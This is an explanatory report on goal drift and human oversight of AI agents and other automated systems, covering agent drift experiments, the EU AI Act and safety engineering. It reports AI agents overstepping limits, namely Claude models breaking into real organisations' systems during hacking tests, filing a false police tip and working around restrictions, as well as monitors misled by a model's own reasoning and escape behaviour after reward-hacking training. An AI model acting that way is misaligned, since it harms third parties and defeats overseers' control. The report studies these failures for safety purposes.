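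Hafezizadeh attributed the fall in violations by all drivers to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests that some people change their behaviour after a $300 ticket. At $300 each, Waymo's 19 violations would have cost it $5,700, too little to matter to a company of its size. But a software update can change how thousands of cars drive within two weeks, whereas a ticket changes only one driver's behaviour. An update can also make the cars drive worse, as one did in September 2025.

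## AI agents that depart from their instructions

Waymo traced its cars' mistakes around school buses to a new software release. But an AI agent can depart from its instructions during a single job, without a software change.

An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A user gives it a task, for instance finding the cheapest supplier of a machine part. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to a record of the job. The model reads the record and writes the next command, repeating this until the job ends or someone stops it.

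The agent relies almost entirely on that record. At the start, the record contains little except the instruction. After a few hours, the instruction may be two lines followed by several thousand lines of web pages, error messages and the agent's own commands. Researchers call a departure from the original instruction during such a job *goal drift*, and they have proposed several causes. The instruction may lose influence because it is so far back in the record. The agent may also copy its own earlier behaviour, since language models tend to continue patterns in a text.

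An agent may also pursue a sub-goal at the expense of its main task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that spend effort on actions that seem reasonable at the time but contribute little to the task. An agent looking for the cheapest supplier might spend an hour perfecting a table of delivery times. When several agents share a job, one can put its own role ahead of the common goal. A common case is a checking agent that keeps rejecting answers that are good enough.

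### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first comprehensive measurements of goal drift over long tasks. They had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the simulation forced it to choose between the two. Each step represented three months, in which the agent received news and prices and could buy or sell stocks.

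The researchers did not rely on what an agent said about its goal. They measured where it put the money:

drift = share invested in the right stocks in an undisturbed run − share in the test run

If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60 percent during the test, its drift was 0.2.

In one experiment, the agent faced 30 steps of pressure from investors' emails complaining about the fund's direction and news articles about competitors' success, but nobody told it to change its goal. With a plain instruction, the models' drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Nearly all of the drift disappeared when the instruction also included two sentences calling the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and telling it to ignore the other.

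The same wording worked less well in another experiment, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal and then switch to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when this temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write).

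The models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy more of them. A supervisor could easily miss a failure to sell, because there is no action to check.

Arike and colleagues also tested two of the proposed causes, distance from the instruction and copying. To see whether distance was enough to cause drift, they filled the record with a single token repeated thousands of times, and most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced only the agent's own earlier turns with random strings. Agents drifted more when the record contained more of these strings. Copying therefore seems to matter more than distance, but most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

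### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the agent's whole portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with 70 percent of its portfolio in the right stocks, 20 percent in the wrong ones and 10 percent in cash scores 0.25. If the agent corrects itself, the score returns to zero only after it has also sold the wrong stocks.

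The researchers then had some of these models take over a job from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted.

| Test | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the start | 30 | Almost no drift in any of the newer models |
| Pressure, taking over from GPT-4o mini | 10, after 30 by GPT-4o mini | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal |
| Temporary goal, taking over from GPT-4o mini | 10, after 42 by GPT-4o mini | Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift |
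| Goal reversed in the instructions | 10, after 15 with the old goal | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal |

An agent that behaves well by itself may therefore still inherit drift from another agent. This matters in practice because agents increasingly work in teams and pass records to one another. But the pressure test used only one of GPT-4o mini's records, so it shows that models can inherit drift, not how often they would.

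Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. Several models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. When the researchers stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared. Other models improved slightly or not at all, so clearer wording is worth trying first but may not be enough.

The reversed-goal test is the most relevant one for an operator who wants to correct an agent during a job. Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions without announcing the change, and two models carried on as before. Announcing the change might have worked better. Still, an operator who edits an agent's standing instructions should check that its actions change too, or restart it with its history cleared.

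Drift from an instruction is not always bad. In a second set of tests, the agent was told to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while critically ill patients died waiting. An agent that began to put the sickest patients first would count as drifting. The tests measure whether the agent obeys its instruction, which may itself need correcting.

### Tests that reached real systems

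Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures provide evidence about some of these newer models, though the failures were of a different kind.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

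All four happened in tests of hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran tests for it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, neither company knew about the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

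The designers wrongly assumed that the test environment was sealed, so their prompts put no limits on where the models could look for the secret. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, which is normal for such tests but left little else to stop the models.

The statement about internet access also gave the models a false picture of their surroundings. Anthropic first thought this explained most of what had happened, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

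Anthropic reran parts of the jobs with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual results from the job without what came before were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the earlier results affected how the model interpreted new evidence, somewhat as the earlier record affected the agents in the trading tests.

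Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Such clues had little effect on Mythos 5 until they left no doubt.

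In runs lasting between 10 and 34 hours, none of these models forgot its task, and Anthropic found no sign that they pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Some tried to stop. One, an internal research model, broke off its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the job. Keeping to the assigned goal would have counted as no drift in the trading test, but the models crossed limits that their designers had taken for granted and never written down. Menon and colleagues note that agents that hold firmly to a goal may also be harder to correct, so a low drift score is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

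### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude's actions included submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false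 homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the model filled in the form. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so its filter had prevented any harm long before Anthropic contacted them.

Whoever designed that task evidently assumed that an agent could practise on live websites without affecting anyone. In most of the other cases, the mistaken assumption was that an agent will stop when it can't complete a task as given. Claude instead worked around the restriction, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Users want persistence in many jobs, since an agent that gave up whenever a web page failed to load would be of little use. It may be hard to train a model to keep trying in that case but stop at a deliberate restriction.

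### Cutting the connection or changing the agent

After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it had checked its security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean post on the programmers' forum PyTorchKR that summarizes the report. This is an output fix, since the models behave as before but can't reach anything outside. It works immediately, and Anthropic believes the four hacking incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

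But isolation is only a temporary solution for agents whose job is to use the web, because customers will connect them to it. Some tests also require internet access. In a separate incident in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access.

Changing the design of the tests takes little effort and directly addresses the false assumptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for testers to verify before every test that the environment is isolated, to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a claim is then false and gives the agent no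 guidance. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look outside the permitted area when a task is impossible.

According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic thought clearer tasks might have prevented some of the October failures, but pointed out that people give agents vague tasks every day. An agent in ordinary use therefore has to behave sensibly even when nobody has listed what it must not do.

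The remaining option is training. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but 30 percent is still far too high to rely on training alone. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

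Anthropic also does not know exactly what to change, because it did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, especially ones that a model can solve only by cheating, since models learn habits that earn reward. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. Such tasks can therefore produce this behaviour, although the experiment can't show that they did so in Mythos 5.

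Removing the flawed tasks was also difficult. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. Automated monitors picked out suspicious tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and those tasks stayed in use.

Isolation was the right first response because it stops the harm while the slower work goes on. The connection has to be restored eventually, so whether the problem comes back will depend mostly on the training.

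### Approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked the user to approve each action by default. Approving each action lets a person prevent a harmful step, which later review cannot do, but it takes a lot of attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience, according to data Anthropic published in early 2026 in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. People with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, according to the summary site jc-aiwiki.

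This could be the kind of complacency seen in experiments with automation. But the data do not show how often mistakes got through, so users may equally have learned which jobs they can safely leave to the agent. Anthropic, quoted in The Greek Courier (2026), adds that some people may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who found the agent unreliable are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

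In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace user approval in Claude Code with an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. Anthropic sells the product and ran the tests itself, but the result is plausible because people tend to approve requests they see all day. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another route. This is helpful if the first command was merely clumsy, but if the block marks a real limit, it is close to the persistence that caused trouble in October.

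Another weakness of approval is that it covers only the actions an agent proposes. Neither a patient user nor better software can remove this limit. In the trading experiments, agents drifted mostly by failing to sell, so a person approving every purchase would have had nothing to reject. To catch this, someone would have had to compare the whole portfolio with the goal.

### Watching and interrupting

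Experienced users seem to rely more on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often than new users, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. The typical stretch of work between a user's messages lasts only about 45 seconds, so there is usually little to watch. But the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and a person is unlikely to watch closely for that long.

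The agent can also stop by itself. According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are useful because the user gets a specific question when the answer matters. But they depend on the agent recognising that something is unclear, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption that a real company was part of the exercise.

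An agent also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Giving it a working way to end the task and report a problem might have prevented the harm with almost no effort.

Software can monitor an agent for longer than a person can. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. However, Anthropic tested the monitors on incidents it already knew about, and they may do worse on new kinds of failure.

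### Reviewing afterwards

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had ended. Sampling can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed one run in every 100, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been

1 − 0.99<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.07

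or about 7 percent.

Even a full review can miss incidents if it searches the wrong records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but left out a set of tests that also had internet access, including the one in which the January incident occurred. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

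Reviewing an agent's records can reveal causes that are invisible while the agent is working, though it can't undo an attack or withdraw a false tip. Anthropic had to go back over the records to correct its first explanation and to rerun the jobs with altered evidence. It also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the records and speak to Anthropic's staff. An outside reviewer is useful here because Anthropic's first account of the incidents was too favourable to its models.

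Reviewers who rely on a model's written reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning after a job and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour in the most advanced models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor that also checks the agent's actions and network traffic has evidence independent of the agent's own account, much as the cameras on Austin's school buses were independent of Waymo's software.

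## The European Union's legal requirement of human oversight

Anthropic could decide for itself how closely to supervise its agents, but European law will soon require human oversight for some uses of AI. The AI Act, a European Union (EU) regulation that came into force in August 2024, reserves most of its detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are designed for uses listed as sensitive. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these uses include scoring exams, assessing loan applicants and sorting CVs for recruitment.

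The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it (called the operator earlier in this report). Their duties concerning high-risk systems do not apply yet. For the listed uses, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment passed in July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

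### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This is the part of Article 14 most relevant to drift. Meeting this requirement depends on the provider supplying usable information, and a vague warning like the US Army's about "very long run times" would hardly be enough.

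The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the legal consequences of doing so. Awareness does not always prevent the bias. In the laboratory, students who knew that their computer aid made mistakes often followed it anyway.

Next, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 70 needs to know whether the applicant has a 70 percent chance of doing the job well or a better CV than 70 percent of the other applicants. The correct interpretation can also vary between workplaces, as it did between hospitals with the sepsis score.

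Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A button for this is easy to provide, but few recruiters, for example, will press it if they have to justify every override in writing and don't have to justify accepting the system's choice.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Which state is safe depends on the task. A robotaxi in front of a school bus is safest when it stays where it is. A hiring tool that stops halfway through a pile of applications must not leave the rest marked as rejected.

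For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, so the exception covers some of the uses in which a false match would do the most harm.

### Who has to do it

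Article 14 describes what overseers can do, but the obligation falls on the provider, who must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg concludes that the main responsibility therefore lies with the provider, and notes that the Act contains few technical specifications.

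The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system operates, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.

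The deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

The July amendment weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers, so the change matters less for those systems.

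A deployer can also become a provider. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), this happens if, for example, an organisation puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system or builds an agent to sift CVs. The organisation then takes on the provider's duties, including those that deal most directly with drift.

### The articles that deal with drift

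Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to guard against risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. One of those requirements, set out in Article 9, is a risk management system that the provider must maintain and update throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reassess them based on experience after sale, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible before relying on warnings or training. In principle, this obliges the provider to revisit its assumptions about the system's users and surroundings.

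Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence future inputs, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Predictive policing is one example. Another is a hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it selected, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. The requirement concerns systems that adapt automatically, so it may not cover one that engineers retrain once a year, even though the retraining data can have the same flaw.

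Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*. The law firm CMS summarises this as everything a provider does to collect and review experience with its systems in use, so it can identify any need for corrective action. The recital on monitoring, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, describes it as key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

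The EU has not yet settled how closely providers must monitor their systems. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin. The amendment removed the Commission's power to make the template binding, so that firms could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

The Act also limits how a provider may respond to drift. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Recital 128 describes such a modification as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose.

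For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exception resembles the American change control plans for medical devices, except that the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment and needs no outside body to authorise the changes.

The rule applies only when somebody changes the system. A change in its surroundings alone does not trigger a new assessment, although the effect on the people it is used to judge may be just as large. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, which could clarify when retraining is routine and when it creates a new system.

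### Which corrections the duties call for

The people who oversee a system under Article 14 can correct only its outputs. The provider is mostly responsible for correcting the model, its goal or the designers' assumptions.

| Duty | Who has it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Enable people to override or stop the system (Article 14) | Provider, for the deployer's overseers to use | Output fix |
| Suspend use of a risky system (Article 26) | Deployer | Output fix |
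| Keep input data representative (Article 26) | Deployer | Restoring the conditions the designers assumed |
| Deal with feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider | Model update or assumption change |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Provider | Any kind, including goal and assumption changes |
| Monitor performance after sale (Article 72) | Provider | None directly, but it should reveal which is needed |
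| Reassess after a substantial modification (Article 43) | Provider | A check on deeper changes |

The reassessment rule makes sense because a changed goal can introduce new risks, but it also makes correcting a system's goal more expensive than retraining the system for the same goal. A provider that documented yearly retraining in advance for a system that keeps learning can continue without a new assessment. If the provider discovers that the system has been predicting the wrong thing, fixing that may require one. For a hiring tool, the extra cost should be bearable, since the provider does the assessment itself.

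The transitional rule creates a stronger incentive to leave a drifting system alone. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a provider could keep selling an old hiring tool after December 2027. If the tool drifts because the job market has changed, a significant redesign to correct it would bring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

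### Green's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and objected first that people can't do what the policies ask. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and telling them to use their discretion or to give "meaningful" input does not make them better at it. His second objection is that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a system by pointing to the person who checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

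Green proposed *institutional oversight* instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. This would move the main decision from an official with a few minutes per case to a body that can reject the system altogether.

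His first objection partly fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people caught too few errors but did catch some. The second is harder to test, though the Act does prevent its crudest version, in which a firm escapes the rules by adding a person. In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the Commission confirmed that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the guidelines treat oversight as a condition of compliance.

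Some listed systems can be exempt from high-risk status, for instance if they only perform a preparatory task. But according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a tool that ranks applicants by their personal qualities will normally profile them.

The Act still does not meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not require anyone to measure what share of the system's errors they catch. A provider could measure this cheaply by planting known errors among a tool's recommendations. Green designed his remedy for government agencies, though, and a public vote on every private employer's recruitment software would be hard to hold. Independent review of the evidence would be a more realistic substitute, but the Act does not require it for hiring tools.

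### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination, one of the harms that human oversight is supposed to prevent. In their experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

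The professionals were equally likely to follow both systems, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. When they used the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still influenced them somewhat. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

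The decisions were simulated, and a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired may take more care. Still, the participants did this kind of work for a living, and the study had far more of them than most studies of automation bias. Changing what the system recommended reduced discrimination more than having a professional check its recommendations.

One reason may be that discrimination is very hard to see in a single case. Suppose a tool compares 200 pairs of equally qualified men and women and recommends the man in 120. Chance would produce about 100, give or take 7, so the total is suspicious. But a recruiter who sees ten of those pairs will typically find six men and four women recommended, which could easily happen by chance. A better-trained recruiter would have the same difficulty, because detecting the pattern requires someone to count the recommendations across many cases.

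The July amendment makes this easier by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also states that this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

### Conditions under which oversight can work

Researchers who defend human oversight accept much of the evidence against it, but argue that it fails when organisations set it up badly. Experts from several disciplines met at a seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025, and Langer and colleagues report that effective oversight depends on the overseer having knowledge of the relevant facts, power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions.

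The conditions help explain failures that otherwise look unrelated. The Patriot crew could hold fire or restart their computer, but they had no indication that it needed restarting. Facebook's integrity researchers knew what effect the weight on anger was having but could not change it without other people's consent. A bored or exhausted checker may lack self-control. The professionals in the discrimination experiment could reject a recommendation, but those who put their company's interests first arguably lacked the intentions that the role requires.

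Article 14 deals mainly with overseers' knowledge and power, and its clause on automation bias touches on their self-control. Their intentions are harder to legislate for, because an employer can choose recruiters who care about fairness and still reward them for filling vacancies quickly.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS agrees with Green that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harm, and examines the assumptions that lead people to expect otherwise. One is that a system will hand over control in unusual cases. Many systems have no mechanism for this, so the EDPS recommends that designers add one, along with confidence scores and reasons that the overseer can check.

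A decision can also be effectively automated when a person makes it in the end. In 2017 Durham police in England began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on such recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor wants the deployer to arrange oversight as if the system were deciding alone. This would stop a firm from citing the person at the end as its main safeguard.

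The EDPS also warns against assuming that overseers have real authority. Its example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. This example is also a warning for Green's proposal, because replacing a clerk with a committee doesn't help if the committee has no veto either.

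Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed the seminar's ideas into a framework. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the *systemic* layer, a designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system. In the *compliance* layer, a hospital's compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports.

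This division meets part of Green's first objection, because one person no longer has to detect a slow trend while dealing with individual cases, and the people who do look at trends can order more than corrections to outputs. Gaube and colleagues also share his second concern, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They offer a definition, a template and a list of open questions, but no trial. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so an organisation that follows the framework still has to measure whether it works.

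### A hiring tool that gets worse

Suppose that a firm starts selling a new CV-ranking tool in January 2028, when the Act's requirements for hiring tools are in force. An employer uses it to shortlist 50 applicants a month. At first, interviewers find 80 percent of them suitable. Then the job market changes, and the share falls by one percentage point a month, reaching 69 percent in December. (All the figures are invented.)

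The recruiter who oversees the tool sees about 40 suitable candidates in January and 34 or 35 in December. Each month's figure also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8

so a control chart with its lower limit three standard deviations below 40 would signal at 31 or fewer. The typical December figure is still above that. Adding up the shortfall would reveal the decline, but only towards the end of the year, when it would total about 33 candidates against chance variation of about 10.

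The provider could see the decline much sooner. If 200 similar employers use the tool, it shortlists 10,000 applicants a month, of whom about 8,000 are suitable at first. The standard deviation is 40, and the lower limit is 7,880. February's figure of about 7,900 would usually be above that limit, but March's 7,800 would usually be below it.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, so the provider would be obliged to notice the problem. But it knows how the interviews went only if employers tell it. Employers must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so what they have to record depends largely on what the provider wrote in those instructions. If the instructions call for monthly interview results from every employer, the provider should find the problem in March. If they call only for reports of malfunctions,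 each employer may comply fully and still send nothing useful, because the tool has not malfunctioned in any way that a single employer can see.

The recruiter has no separate duty under the Act to detect the trend. The employer must appoint somebody competent and provide the necessary support, which could reasonably include monthly totals. It must also tell the provider about relevant findings. If the employer's own data caused the decline, for example because it started submitting CVs in a format the tool reads badly, the employer would also have to correct that.

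It is less certain that anyone would have to stop using the tool. The employer has to suspend use only if there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas a general loss of accuracy mostly wastes interviewers' time. If the tool had instead become worse at recognising good candidates over 50, the decline could amount to discrimination, and the employer would have to act once it had reason to suspect this.

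Even the provider's monthly figure would miss some failures, since nobody interviews the applicants whom the tool rejects. The tool could reject more and more suitable people while its shortlists stayed just as good. To detect this, an employer would have to interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random, which the Act does not expressly require. The provider and private employers would have none of these duties if the tool had gone on sale in November 2027 and its design had not changed since.

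## A proposal to monitor the assumptions behind the controls

The AI Act requires firms to monitor high-risk systems but largely leaves them to decide what to look for. As a general answer, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has proposed that designers write down the assumptions that a system's safety depends on, and that somebody keep checking whether they still hold.

Leveson's proposal in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013) starts from the view that most major accidents follow a long, gradual change in how people run a system. She calls this change an organisation's drift towards higher risk, an idea that comes largely from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen.

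### Why working practice moves towards danger

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: business failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones and workers the easier ones, so practice tends to move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

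Backup safeguards can hide drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of 100. All three will fail together in one emergency out of a million. If two crews each stop maintaining a different safeguard because it seems unnecessary, and both safeguards stop working, the plant will fail in one emergency out of 100. Until then, daily operation will look the same. Each crew may believe the other safeguards still work.

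Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different departments and companies had added equipment, overloaded lorries, let too many passengers on board, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save time or money in their own work, and none could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen concluded that in such a situation an ordinary slip can set off an accident, and that without that slip, another would probably have caused it later.

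That last claim is hard to test. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to cause it, but not that they caused it in any particular accident.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns help, but only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

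### The helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and a radar aircraft was controlling both flights.

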